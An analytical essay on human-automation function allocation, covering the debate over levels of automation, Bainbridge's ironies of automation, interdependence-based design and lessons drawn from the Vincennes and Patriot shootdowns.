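Wickens replied in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017), where he proposed simplifying the model in some respects and elaborating it in others to make it more useful in design. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, explains that Wickens wanted the revised model to account for sudden changes in how people respond from one level to the next. The jump in losses between analysis and choice of action would be one such change. If the jump is real, a designer could do without most of the ten levels and ask mainly whether the machine chooses the action.

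Endsley also thought levels useful, but as one part of a broader model that includes the display, how people and automation interact, and what helps operators notice problems. Such a model fits her two experiments with Kaber better than one based on level alone, because the same kind of change in level had opposite effects on workload in the two tasks. But a model with more factors needs more data to test, and Jamieson and Skraaning thought the whole approach had failed because it lacked supporting data.

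Others in the exchange were less willing to defend levels. Cummings thought designers could use them only to classify systems. Sheridan, who had helped devise the ten levels, suggested that a science of function allocation might be unachievable, according to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. His doubt is about dividing work between people and machines in general, so it would also apply to any replacement for levels.

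### A test with nuclear-plant crews

The critics also had their own data. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed operators in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant. Crews tested the plant's pressure relief system, following the procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer help. Situation awareness rose as the computer did more, although it had been predicted to fall. Workload did not fall, and crews handled faults such as a valve that would not close about equally well at every degree.

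Wickens and Onnasch's team objected that this was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect, because the valve had failed but the computer guiding the crew through the procedure had not. A computer that keeps working during a fault might well make the fault easier to handle. To test the effect, the experimenters would have had to switch off the computer or have it recommend a wrong step.

This objection is strong, and the critics' own papers show how easy it is to confuse a failure of the plant with a failure of the automation. When a valve sticks, for example, the plant has failed but the computer is still operating normally. In 2018, the critics classified the experiment's preliminary results as routine performance. In 2020, they presented their results as performance during failures and stated that they had no measure of routine performance.

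The two sides also disagreed about the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators filled out a questionnaire about which readings had been important. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators' ratings were closer to the prediction, since they reported more trouble staying involved in the work as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings less weight because performance had not changed.

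Each condition had only eight crews. If eight crews work under two arrangements that truly differ by half a standard deviation, a standard test will detect the difference only about 23 per cent of the time. For a full standard deviation, the chance is about 68 per cent. The critics replied that null results are still informative, and that they suspected the effects outside the laboratory were trivially small. Eight crews would be unlikely to reveal effects that small, so the experiment is better evidence against a large loss than against a small one.

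A non-significant result does not show whether automation makes no difference or the experiment was inconclusive. Future experiments could separate these cases by reporting a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if automation makes no difference, divided by their probability if it does. A factor of 10 would be strong evidence for no effect, while a factor near 1 would mean the experiment could not distinguish the two possibilities.

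### What counts as a failure

The dispute over the valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to classify automation failures. *Framing Automation and Human Error in the Context of the Skill, Rule* (van Paassen, Landman and colleagues, 2024) describes three of their categories. In an elementary failure, a part of the automation stops working. A systemic failure results from how pieces of equipment or software interact. The third kind is a breakdown between the automation and the person, such as mode confusion.

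Most laboratory experiments test elementary failures, but accidents often involve the other kinds. Van Paassen's team discusses MCAS, software on Boeing's 737 MAX that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to a stall. Each push lasted 8.5 seconds, and the software repeated it while the conditions held. On the two flights that crashed, the sensor was wrong and the software worked as programmed. Designers and test pilots had expected crews to respond with an existing checklist. But the bad sensor also set off many other alarms, so the pilots were already working on several problems when the nose went down. An experiment in which the automation switches off would not show how people cope with such a situation.

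Experiments also tend to include several failures in one session. People often miss the first failure and detect later ones better, so these experiments may underestimate the losses in a job where the automation fails once a year. They can also overestimate losses, because experimenters usually schedule failures at random, so participants can't learn when to distrust the automation. An operator who has used a system for years may know that it works poorly in heavy rain, for example, and watch it more closely then.

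Research on cars hasn't settled the question either. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some studies found unsuitable levels of workload under partial automation, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving.

*To automate or not to automate* (2023) proposes avoiding the problem by leaving a task manual until automation can take it over completely. People would then never have to supervise a machine that does most of a job but might need them to take over. This "cliff-edge" principle would suit a task that people can do adequately by hand in the meantime. It helps less on a warship if the crew is too slow to stop a missile by hand and the software still makes mistakes.

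### Whether levels help designers and buyers

Levels could predict performance poorly and still be useful for describing a system, writing a policy or telling a supplier what to build. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a 2013 report to the Federal Aviation Administration by a working group on flight-deck automation. Several airlines had started with policies that rigidly defined levels in a simple hierarchy and told pilots to use them. With experience, some concluded that the hierarchy did not exist and changed their policies to let pilots choose whatever combination of features suited the situation.

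Their difficulty was that pilots select the features of the automatic flight system separately. Four of these features are the autopilot, the flight director (which shows the pilot how to steer), the automatic throttle and the flight-management computer. If each can be on or off, there are $2^4 = 16$ combinations. A scale that adds the features in a fixed order has only five levels, from none to all four, and leaves out the other eleven combinations. For example, it may have no level for a pilot flying by hand with the automatic throttle on.

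Oil drillers had a similar experience. A technical group on drilling automation considered the ten levels and a later scale by Endsley and Kaber over five or six meetings. At a workshop in September 2014, Clinton Chapman, a software architect at the oil-services company Schlumberger, asked whether anyone was finding the idea useful, and nobody said yes. These reports from practitioners don't measure whether designs improved after they gave up levels, but they still count as evidence on usefulness because the practitioners had seriously tried to use the scales.

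Car makers, however, have adopted levels widely. The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5, and says they are meant to aid clear communication and impose no requirements. The scheme leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, so a buyer who knows a car is level 2 still can't tell whether it will brake by itself for a pedestrian.

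Kaber still thinks levels are useful at the start of a project, when designers can use them to list the feasible ways of dividing the work before turning to other methods for the details. The MIT levels served a similar purpose in 1978. But this use leaves many practical questions open, and Jamieson and Skraaning encountered some of them while planning highly automated nuclear plants. They asked whether operators should deal with many separate automatic systems or with a single one that coordinates the rest, and whether one member of the crew or all of them should communicate with the automation. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels.

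### What the Pentagon's advisers recommended

The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the Defense Department stop defining levels of autonomy. Its main reason was that levels draw attention to the computer, while the military needs to design the collaboration between the computer and its users. A single level also suggests that a whole system has a fixed amount of autonomy, although the division of work may differ between functions and change during a mission. Shneiderman (2020) quotes from the board's criticism in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*.

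Instead of using levels, the board proposed looking at each system in terms of the people it serves, the phases of a mission and the trade-offs its designers make. On the invented warship, the radar operator, the officer who decides whether to fire and the commander of the group of ships need different things from the software. Software that plans the route on a quiet passage might have a much smaller role during an attack. An example of a trade-off is tuning a plan so closely to the expected conditions that it copes badly with a surprise.

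This framework addresses several faults of the ten levels, including giving one number to a whole ship, but it is harder to use in a contract. A buyer can require "level 4 for decisions" in one line and check whether the supplier has delivered it, whereas the board's approach requires the buyer and the supplier to work out who does what in each phase. The framework also makes no prediction about workload or recovery, so it replaces levels as a way of describing systems but does not help answer whether levels of automation predict performance.

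Shneiderman, a computer scientist, objects to another assumption behind the scale, that people must lose control as computers gain it. He treats human control and computer automation as separate dimensions and argues that good designs can have a lot of both. Suppose the warship's software tracks every contact, and the officer can see how it produced each track, correct the track, and change the software's rules at any time. The ship has more automation than it would if contacts were plotted by hand, and the officer arguably has more control as well.

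The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, 3000.09, revised in January 2023, sorts weapons into categories rather than levels, based on how they come to attack a target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive calls an autonomous weapon operator-supervised if operators can watch it and stop it. In the radar example, semi-autonomous weapons correspond roughly to level 5, operator-supervised weapons to level 6, and autonomous weapons without supervision to level 8. The directive also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it provides no scale for measuring those levels.

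## The case for designing people and machines as one system

The comparison rule and the levels of automation both treat the person and the machine as separate and divide the work between them. Jordan also treated them as separate, although he wanted designers to ask how each could support the other. In 1983 Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed treating the people and machines doing a job as one "cognitive system", which uses knowledge of itself and its surroundings to plan and change its actions. They later called this a joint cognitive system. An analyst judges it by how well the whole system keeps control of its situation.

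The new unit changes which measurements matter. Suppose a warship's software misidentifies 5 per cent of contacts, and the operator who checks it misidentifies 10 per cent when he works alone. Assume that the two always settle a disagreement correctly. The share of contacts that stay wrong is then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = P(\text{software wrong}) \times P(\text{operator wrong} \mid \text{software wrong}).$$

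If the operator and the software err independently, both are wrong in $0.05 \times 0.10$, or 0.5 per cent, of cases. If the operator relies on the same misleading radio reply as the software, he is wrong whenever it is, and the figure is 5 per cent. Separate tests of the operator and the software cannot distinguish these two situations. Knowing that the operator is flexible and the software consistent, and so complementary in Jordan's sense, does not help either. The designer therefore has to test them together.

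However, control of a situation is harder to score than errors per hundred contacts. The analyst also has to decide where the system ends. If an air-traffic centre ashore could identify the contact in one telephone call, the centre arguably belongs to the joint system too.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In the same year, *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained how automation can make an operator's job harder. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, with some examples from cockpits. She used "irony" to mean a combination of circumstances that produces the opposite of what one might expect.

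Bainbridge's argument begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to remove them. Designers make errors too, and she thought these could be a major source of operating problems, though people who had collected figures were reluctant to publish them. The designer also leaves the operator any tasks that the designer cannot work out how to automate. The operator ends up watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

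Taking over manual control requires practice. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting smoothly with a few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct himself. A skilled operator who has only watched for years becomes inexperienced again, and may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from his own clumsy control. He also has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally and controlling it takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have those skills.

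The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. People who ran plants manually sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator responding to an alarm does not have time to do this.

People also have trouble monitoring automated systems. Citing Mackworth, Bainbridge wrote that nobody can keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. This overstates Mackworth's results, which showed a modest decline. An alarm can replace this monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not guarantee attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. And if a computer makes decisions faster than operators can and uses more factors, they cannot check its decisions as they happen, only judge whether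 the results look acceptable.

De Winter and Dodou found several of these points in the 1951 report.

| Bainbridge's point | The 1951 report |
|---|---|
| Designers who distrust operators make errors themselves | Made a related point about people who maintain and calibrate machines |
| Operators get whatever designers cannot automate | Asked for active, interesting human work, but did not describe this cause |
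| Skills decay without use | Stated it for pilots who rely on automatic pilots |
| New operators may never acquire the skills | Came close, in noting that assistants who could not see the controller's work learned little |
| The person taking over lacks a current picture | Stated it |
| People are poor at watching for rare faults | Stated it, also citing Mackworth |
| A person has to check a machine that outperforms him | Not in the passages de Winter and Dodou cite |
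| The most successful automation may need the most operator training | Came close, in expecting extra training for emergencies |

De Winter and Dodou therefore call the later discussion of the ironies ironic. They are right about the three ironies that the table marks as stated, and those three are very important. Bainbridge's main addition was to connect them by pointing out that the better the automation works, the less practice the operator gets at the job he must do when it stops.

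Bainbridge also described how automatic control can hide a fault. Suppose a tank develops a leak that grows by one litre a second every minute. A controller holds the level steady by opening the inlet valve, which can supply up to ten litres a second more than normal. After ten minutes the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall. She wanted automatic systems to monitor for unusual movements of this kind and to fail obviously. One version of the Fitts list counted "graceful degradation" as a human advantage, but she did not want computers to imitate it, because people have trouble noticing a gradual failure.

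Bainbridge's remedies depended on how quickly a failure develops. If it develops within seconds, a plant needs a reliable automatic response whatever it costs, and if that is impossible and the consequences are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. Where there is more time, operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The Warminster experiments later gave some support to periods of manual control, since ten minutes of manual work improved people's monitoring afterwards. At one automated plant Bainbridge knew of, operators switched to manual control at night on their own initiative, unless managers were present.

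*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the ironies remained. A more recent blog post by a practitioner, *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies Bainbridge's argument to office workers who supervise AI agents but adds no new evidence for it. The difficulty of checking the work carries over most directly. If an agent finishes a task every minute and its supervisor needs an hour to verify one, she can check only one in sixty and must take the rest on trust. How much skill she loses depends on whether she still does any of the work herself.

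### The argument against substitution

Nadine Sarter, Woods and Charles Billings gave the substitution myth its name in 1997. It is the belief that a machine can take over a function and leave the rest of the work unchanged. Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, used the idea to reject function allocation based on lists. Their argument has four steps:

1. The lists assume that people and machines have fixed strengths and weaknesses, so a designer can substitute one for the other.
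2. In practice, automation changes the work that remains. People adapt their skills and routines, take on new tasks and make new kinds of error.
3. These effects are differences in kind, which a count of functions on each side does not capture.
4. Designers should therefore stop asking who does what and ask how to make people and machines "get along together".

There is good evidence for the second step. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes a study of anaesthetic teams who received new computer monitors for heart surgery. Before each operation, technicians had to plug in the cables, label and zero the channels, and arrange the readings in a window that stayed in place. The teams came to call the result the "normal" screen. Nobody had this task before the monitors arrived, so it could not have appeared on a list of existing functions to allocate.

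Automation may not reduce the amount of work either. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues cite Woods and Hollnagel's law of stretched systems, under which organisations use any improvement to demand more or faster work. If software halves the time an operator spends on each contact and the Navy then gives him twice as many contacts, his workload does not change.

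The first step is fair to the comparison rule taken literally. It is less fair to methods that require the designer to re-examine the human job, such as those of Pulliam and colleagues (1983) and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). De Winter and Dodou defend even the original list, because it credited people with unique abilities. But a designer can believe in those abilities and still overlook how automating the tracking will affect the operator's identifications.

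The weakest step in the argument is the last, the conclusion that "who does what" is the wrong question. If Dekker and Woods are right about automation, the whole system's chance of success is $P(a_1, a_2, \ldots, a_n)$, where $a_i$ is whoever performs function $i$, and $P$ does not separate into one term for each function. The comparison rule can then lead to a bad design, but the designer still has to choose every $a_i$. The argument therefore supports only the smaller claim that the question cannot be answered one function at a time.

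The critics have a practical point. Even the work on the radar contact can be divided in 729 ways, and no project can test them all with crews who have had months to adapt. A designer who cannot calculate $P$ has reason to put more effort into helping people notice and correct a bad division.

### Air-traffic controllers as managers of exceptions

Dekker and Woods had earlier studied the "free flight" proposals of the 1990s, in which planners wanted to remove routine work from air traffic controllers. Pilots would choose their own routes and use new equipment to keep clear of one another. Controllers would step in only for exceptional situations. In theory, this leaves controllers with a smaller version of their old job.

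*To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999) describes an exercise in which four working controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher met to work through a problem, using mock pages from a future rule book and a still picture of a radar screen. Two streams of traffic were about to cross when one aircraft lost its radio. It had just reported starting a climb, and its altitude reporting also failed. It was heading for its home base but might land somewhere nearer.

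The group first tried to predict what the aircraft would do, but could not agree. One controller then proposed taking control of all the incoming traffic and spacing it five miles apart. Others called this a mad scramble, and one thought the spacing might be twice what was necessary. They considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre, but this would have swamped the controller with messages. They then considered controlling only the leading aircraft, but this might have put them in the way of those behind. Someone suggested a general warning, but nobody knew what to say in it about what the silent aircraft would do. In the end, one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

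A hypothetical calculation shows how a controller can get stuck like this. Suppose instructing each aircraft takes half a minute, and the number of aircraft that might be affected falls as the situation becomes clearer.

| Minutes left | Aircraft possibly affected | Minutes needed to instruct them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.5 |

If the controller acts early, he has too many aircraft to deal with in the time available, and if he waits until he knows which ones matter, he has too little time left. Removing the routine instructions also removed his preparation for an emergency, because under conventional control he would already have assigned most aircraft a course and height and would have to move only a few.

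A computer that raises an alert at a set threshold does not solve this problem, because the designers have to set the threshold early or late. A different kind of instruction might solve it. In one situation that Dekker and Woods studied, controllers suggested telling aircraft in general where not to fly. In the invented example, a single half-minute broadcast would be feasible at any point in the table.

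The study shows that a difficulty can occur but gives little evidence of how often it would. The picture did not move, the group had no time limit, and nobody tried the same emergency under existing rules for comparison. Dekker and Woods expected that training and experience would make only a marginal difference, but they did not test this. They did have an industrial example from a 1976 report on the Hoogovens steelworks, which described supervisors who could not see what their new automatic controls were doing. The supervisors often let problems grow because they were unsure whether stepping in would interfere with an automatic correction.

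### Seeing what the machine is doing, and changing it

In place of the lists, the critics offer requirements for machines that work with people, many of them taken from studies of human teams. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) started from the observation that people who coordinate must be able to predict one another's attitudes and actions. This depends on common ground, the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. Klein, Woods and colleagues then asked, in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, what it would take to build machines that people could coordinate with in the same way.

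One of the requirements, observability, means that the people working with a machine can see what it is doing, why, and whether it is in difficulty. Another, directability, means that they can change what it is doing without switching it off and doing the whole job themselves. An alarm on the leaking tank's level provides little of either. A display of the inlet valve would show the controller opening it further from the first minute, which would give the operator ten minutes to find the leak. Dekker and Woods asked for similar information in air-traffic control, where machines would show when they are compensating more, before they reach their limits.

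Common ground is harder to build. Suppose the operator works out that an unidentified contact is an airliner avoiding a storm. If he can enter this, the software can stop raising alerts about the odd course, and the operator on the next watch can see why the alerts stopped. The entry should also lapse if the aircraft turns towards the ship, since the storm would no longer explain its course. People do much of this with each other through tacit agreement and small signals, but a designer has to provide for it explicitly when one of the partners is a machine.

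The controllers rejected a constant stream of messages from pilots, which showed that more information is not always better. Designers have to choose what to show and when. Researchers on human-agent teaming now study this problem under the names "transparency" and "explanation". One example is Verhagen's Delft dissertation, *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*.

Bradshaw and colleagues add that people use "autonomy" to mean two different properties. Self-sufficiency is how well a machine can manage without help, and self-directedness is how much freedom people give it. Giving a machine more freedom than it can handle can lead people to trust it too much. The early Mars rovers had the opposite problem. Because failure was so costly, NASA had a large team of engineers direct them closely, which left some of their abilities unused. Even when the two properties match,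 people may have trouble working with a very capable machine if they cannot tell what it will do next.

### An interdependence table for the radar contact

In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (2011), Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues turned this thinking into a design approach called coactive design. They counted function allocation, supervisory control and adaptive automation among the earlier approaches to cooperation, and centred their own on interdependence. Two activities are interdependent if how one party does its part affects how the other can do its part.

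Johnson's group later developed a table for the analysis. The analyst splits a job into parts and asks who could perform each part alone, and how reliably. The analyst then asks whether anyone else could help, either by making the work faster or more reliable or by supplying something it requires. Each useful kind of help is turned into a requirement that specifies what the helper must be able to see, predict and control to give it. The following simplified version is for an invented warship.

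| Function | Performer, working alone | What another party can add | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Software; unreliable in rough seas | The operator rejects echoes from waves | Raw echoes on request; a way to mark an echo as false |
| Track | Software; unreliable when aircraft cross | The operator sorts out the two tracks | A warning before the software is likely to confuse them |
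| Identify | Software; cannot interpret unusual courses | The operator supplies necessary knowledge of weather and local traffic | The clues behind each identity and their age; a way to add a fact and see the effect |
| Judge | Officer; reliable but slow in a raid | Software saves time by ranking the threats | The reasons for each ranking; a way to correct it |
| Act | Weapon; reliable once the officer consents | The officer can cancel a mistaken attack | The time left for cancelling; a single control that does it |
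| Assess | Software; sometimes mistakes debris for the target | A lookout reports what he can see | A way to attach his report to the track |

An ordinary allocation might describe identification as "software proposes, operator accepts or changes". That would allow a screen showing the word "hostile" and two buttons. The interdependence table rules out such a screen because the operator is involved for what he knows about the weather, and the screen gives him no way to contribute it.

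The analyst then repeats the exercise with other performers. For example, the operator might plot a track while the software smooths it. If either of two performers can carry out each of the six functions, there are $2^6 = 64$ ways to do the job, and the crew can switch to another when the software fails or the operator is busy. A static allocation keeps only one. Supporting all 64 would be expensive because each needs displays, training and tests, so the designer still has to choose which to support.

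The second column also records who does what and how well. The method therefore extends function allocation more than it replaces it, and it needs some of the performance data whose absence troubled Price. Its advance is in the last column, which gives an engineer something specific to build.

### The critics' own military connections

The opposition to the lists had both civilian and military sources. Bainbridge wrote about process plants, and NASA funded the project to which the free-flight study belonged. In 1994, an information centre at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base, the successor to the Wright Field where Fitts had worked, published a long report on human error by Woods and colleagues. The Defense Science Board's advice to stop defining levels of autonomy prompted the article by Bradshaw and colleagues, who praised the board for it. They also criticised a Navy programme that had begun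 with the belief that more autonomous machines would allow smaller crews.

One of the critics' favourite comparisons came from the Naval Research Laboratory, where Franklin Taylor had earlier wanted the operator to act as an amplifier. In 1959 he and his colleague Garvey compared some uses of training to Procrustes, the robber of Greek legend who stretched or cut his guests to fit an iron bed. Hollnagel and Woods repeated the comparison in 1983. Several of the critics clearly had an audience in the services, though these connections do not establish that a defence agency paid for the main theoretical papers.

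Hollnagel and Dekker's account of Fitts himself needs some correction. They present him as wanting to make people perform more like machines, and quote a complaint that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". The page they cite for the quotation is in Viteles's foreword to the 1951 report. Fitts argued in 1947 that changes to equipment often achieve more than months of training, which is close to the critics' position.

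### Someone still has to divide the work

Lintern's objection, that engineers will not listen to anyone who abandons the question of who does what, has a practical basis. *Function allocation myths process and emerging methods*, a review from Idaho National Laboratory, begins with the question of whether full automation of a system is mandatory and achievable. Unless it is both, someone has to divide the tasks between people and machines.

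The timing of large projects makes this harder to avoid. *Allocation of Function in early systems design*, a project sponsored by the defence manufacturer BAE Systems, points out that years and millions of pounds can separate a decision about automation from the first chance to evaluate it in a simulation or prototype. By then the decision may be hard to reverse. A navy, for example, must decide how many people a ship will carry long before anyone can watch the crew use its software.

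Some researchers accept both sides. *Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function in Human-Autonomous* (2024) keeps allocation as a method but adopts Dekker and Woods's point that it must cover cooperation as well as individual actions. It also reports a 2019 review by Roth and colleagues, who concluded that allocation is fundamentally about exploring the trade-offs between different ways to divide the work. On that view, a designer might use an interdependence table to compare two or three candidate allocations.

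The robot-arm experiment by Mol and colleagues is another reason to keep asking who should do what, because the division of work mattered even when the person and robot worked on the same surface at the same time.

The critics also have a problem with measurement. Jamieson and Skraaning, who wanted to abandon levels, welcomed models based on teamwork and trust but called them "metaphors". A researcher could make the terms more exact. She could score predictability by freezing a simulation and asking operators what the software will do next. She could score observability by timing how long they take to notice that the software is performing poorly, and directability by timing how long they take to correct it. She would then have to show that higher scores lead to better results for the whole system, especially when something fails. Dekker and Woods's simulation did not compare two designs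 in this way, and the article by Bradshaw and colleagues rests on argument and examples. Researchers have at least tested levels of automation in a meta-analysis.

### The dispute over folk models

The critics also attacked the concepts researchers use to explain how operators behave. In *Human factors and folk models*, Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) took complacency as their main example. They argued that these concepts replace one label with another instead of breaking the first down into things researchers can measure, that no observation can refute them, and that people extend them to situations they were never meant to cover.

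The first two charges are easiest to see in an accident report. Investigators write that an operator missed a warning because he was complacent, and their evidence that he was complacent is that he missed it. If he had noticed the warning, they would have called him alert, so nothing he did could have counted against the explanation.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* in 2008. They defended the concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation, citing many experiments on each. They argued that researchers can measure all three through behaviour, physiological signs and people's own ratings, and can distinguish them from performance. For example, two radar operators may identify contacts equally well while only one has enough attention left for a second job. They also objected that Dekker and Woods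 had misdescribed their 2000 model.

This is a good answer for workload, where a second task gives evidence that does not depend on the first. It is a weaker answer for complacency. The Warminster experiments tested a proper scientific claim, because the prediction that steady reliability would make people miss more faults could have turned out false. But the experiments recorded missed faults, and "complacency" was an interpretation of them.

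Participants in those experiments who checked the gauges less often may have been dividing their attention sensibly rather than being complacent. Participants had ten seconds to notice a fault that the software missed, so to be sure of catching every one they had to check the gauges about 60 times in ten minutes. The better software missed two faults in that time, which makes 30 checks for each fault caught, and every check took attention away from steering and fuel. To call a participant complacent, a researcher has to show that he looked less often than he should have. Eye-tracking can record how often he looked, but how often he should have looked depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

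The critics' own terms need the same scrutiny. After almost any accident, including the mistaken attacks by the cruiser *Vincennes* and by Patriot missile batteries, investigators could say that the crew lost common ground with its software. That explanation is no better than blaming complacency unless they can show, from evidence other than the accident itself, what the crew believed the software was doing.

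## Weapon-system cases as evidence

Writers on function allocation use weapon accidents to illustrate terms, to explain why the accidents happened, or to test theories. An author who uses an accident to illustrate a term such as mode confusion only has to get the facts right. An author who wants to explain an accident has to show that it would have been less likely without the proposed cause. An accident can test a theory only if someone made a prediction beforehand that events could have contradicted.

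Authors have used two cases in particular. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down one British and one American military aircraft.

### The *Vincennes*, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the U.S. cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civil and military aircraft shared. Seven minutes later two of the ship's missiles hit the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry and reported his findings in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Tapes from the ship's Aegis system let him compare what the equipment recorded with what the crew reported.

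Aegis tracked the aircraft correctly. The tapes show it climbing steadily and answering the ship's electronic challenges only with a civil code, but the crew came to believe it was an F-14 fighter. Their first error involved a separate indicator for reading such codes. It picks up replies from a set distance, which the operator has to adjust by hand as an aircraft approaches. The operator selected the airliner over Bandar Abbas and left the distance unchanged for almost 90 seconds, so he may have read a military code from an aircraft on the ground.

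The second error came shortly before the launch, when a petty officer reported that the contact was descending. It was at about 12,000 feet and still climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser could have checked this on the readout in front of him, but he passed the report on without looking. Captain Will Rogers, who was busy with the gunboats and a jammed gun, decided to fire less than four minutes after first learning of the contact.

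Fogarty's published report leaves the section on combat-system doctrine blank, so the mode the ship's missiles were in is not public. Whatever the mode, a supervisor pressed a button to authorise firing, and the captain turned the firing key.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is the US Army's missile system for use against aircraft and ballistic missiles. It fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years as an Army psychologist working on air defence. He reports that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, a system for fighting a nuclear missile attack at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and a wrong identification is more likely.

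On 22 March 2003 a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the software of a Patriot missile battery classed it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The battery sent an electronic friend-or-foe challenge and got no reply, because the Tornado's equipment had a fault that its crew did not know about. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and launched a missile that killed both men aboard the Tornado.

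Afterwards, commanders had batteries keep their launchers on standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had double-checked the target. Later, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. Because they were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but its seeker detected a Navy F-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

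| | Airliner | Tornado | F-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine did | Tracked a climbing aircraft with a civil code | Classed the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile | Reported a missile that did not exist, then fired |
| What people did | Reported a descending F-14 and fired | Accepted the classification and fired | Readied the launchers without meaning to fire |
| Mode | Not public | Accounts differ | Automatic against ballistic missiles |
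| What might have saved the aircraft | Checking the altitude readout | Waiting for its flight path to change | Leaving the launchers on standby |

The F-18 case illustrates mode confusion well. It also shows why critics reject the substitution assumption, since the standby arrangement gave an old order a new and dangerous effect. The case illustrates both points whether or not such accidents are common.

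### Opposite lessons

Fogarty judged that Aegis had performed excellently and concluded that if Rogers had relied solely on its data, he "might not have engaged". On this reading, the crew relied too little on a system whose data were correct. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported the leaked findings in similar terms.

The Patriot shootdowns seem to support the opposite conclusion. The Defense Science Board (2005) described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It recommended giving operators more control. Hawley likewise thought the Army had trusted the system naively. He wrote that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

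Both lessons can be true, because operators can make two kinds of mistake. Let $r$ be the chance that the machine is right about a contact, $w$ the chance that the crew wrongly overrules it when it is right, and $c$ the chance that they catch the mistake when it is wrong. The share of contacts that end in error is then

$$E = rw + (1-r)(1-c).$$

The *Vincennes* crew misjudged an aircraft that their equipment had tracked correctly, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted their equipment's mistake. Suppose the equipment is right 99 per cent of the time, and crews wrongly reject 2 per cent of its correct outputs and catch half of its errors. They will then be wrong in about 2.5 per cent of cases. If new training makes crews more sceptical, so that they catch 90 per cent of the errors but reject 5 per cent of the correct outputs, the error rate doubles to about 5 per cent.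 A commander who had studied only the Tornado would expect that training to help. The accident reports do not give the rates at which crews reject correct outputs or catch errors, so they cannot show whether crews in general trust their equipment too much or too little.

The *Vincennes* shootdown also supports criticism of the equipment. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that Aegis had worked as designed, but he asked for more human engineering of its displays. The large screens that gave the captain his overall picture could not show altitude in real time, and Crowe wanted the vital data on them so that officers did not have to look back and forth. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings similarly cites the shootdown among catastrophes that followed "failures to adequately understand decision support problems".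 Accounts therefore differ on whether the presence of correct data in the system points to crew error or poor design.

The code indicator bears most directly on function allocation. Aegis kept following the aircraft, but the operator had to keep the indicator pointed at it, a routine task of the kind the 1951 lists gave to machines. Fogarty recommended that the Navy look for a way to make the indicator follow the selected track automatically, a small increase in automation after an accident that many people would cite as an example of automation's dangers.

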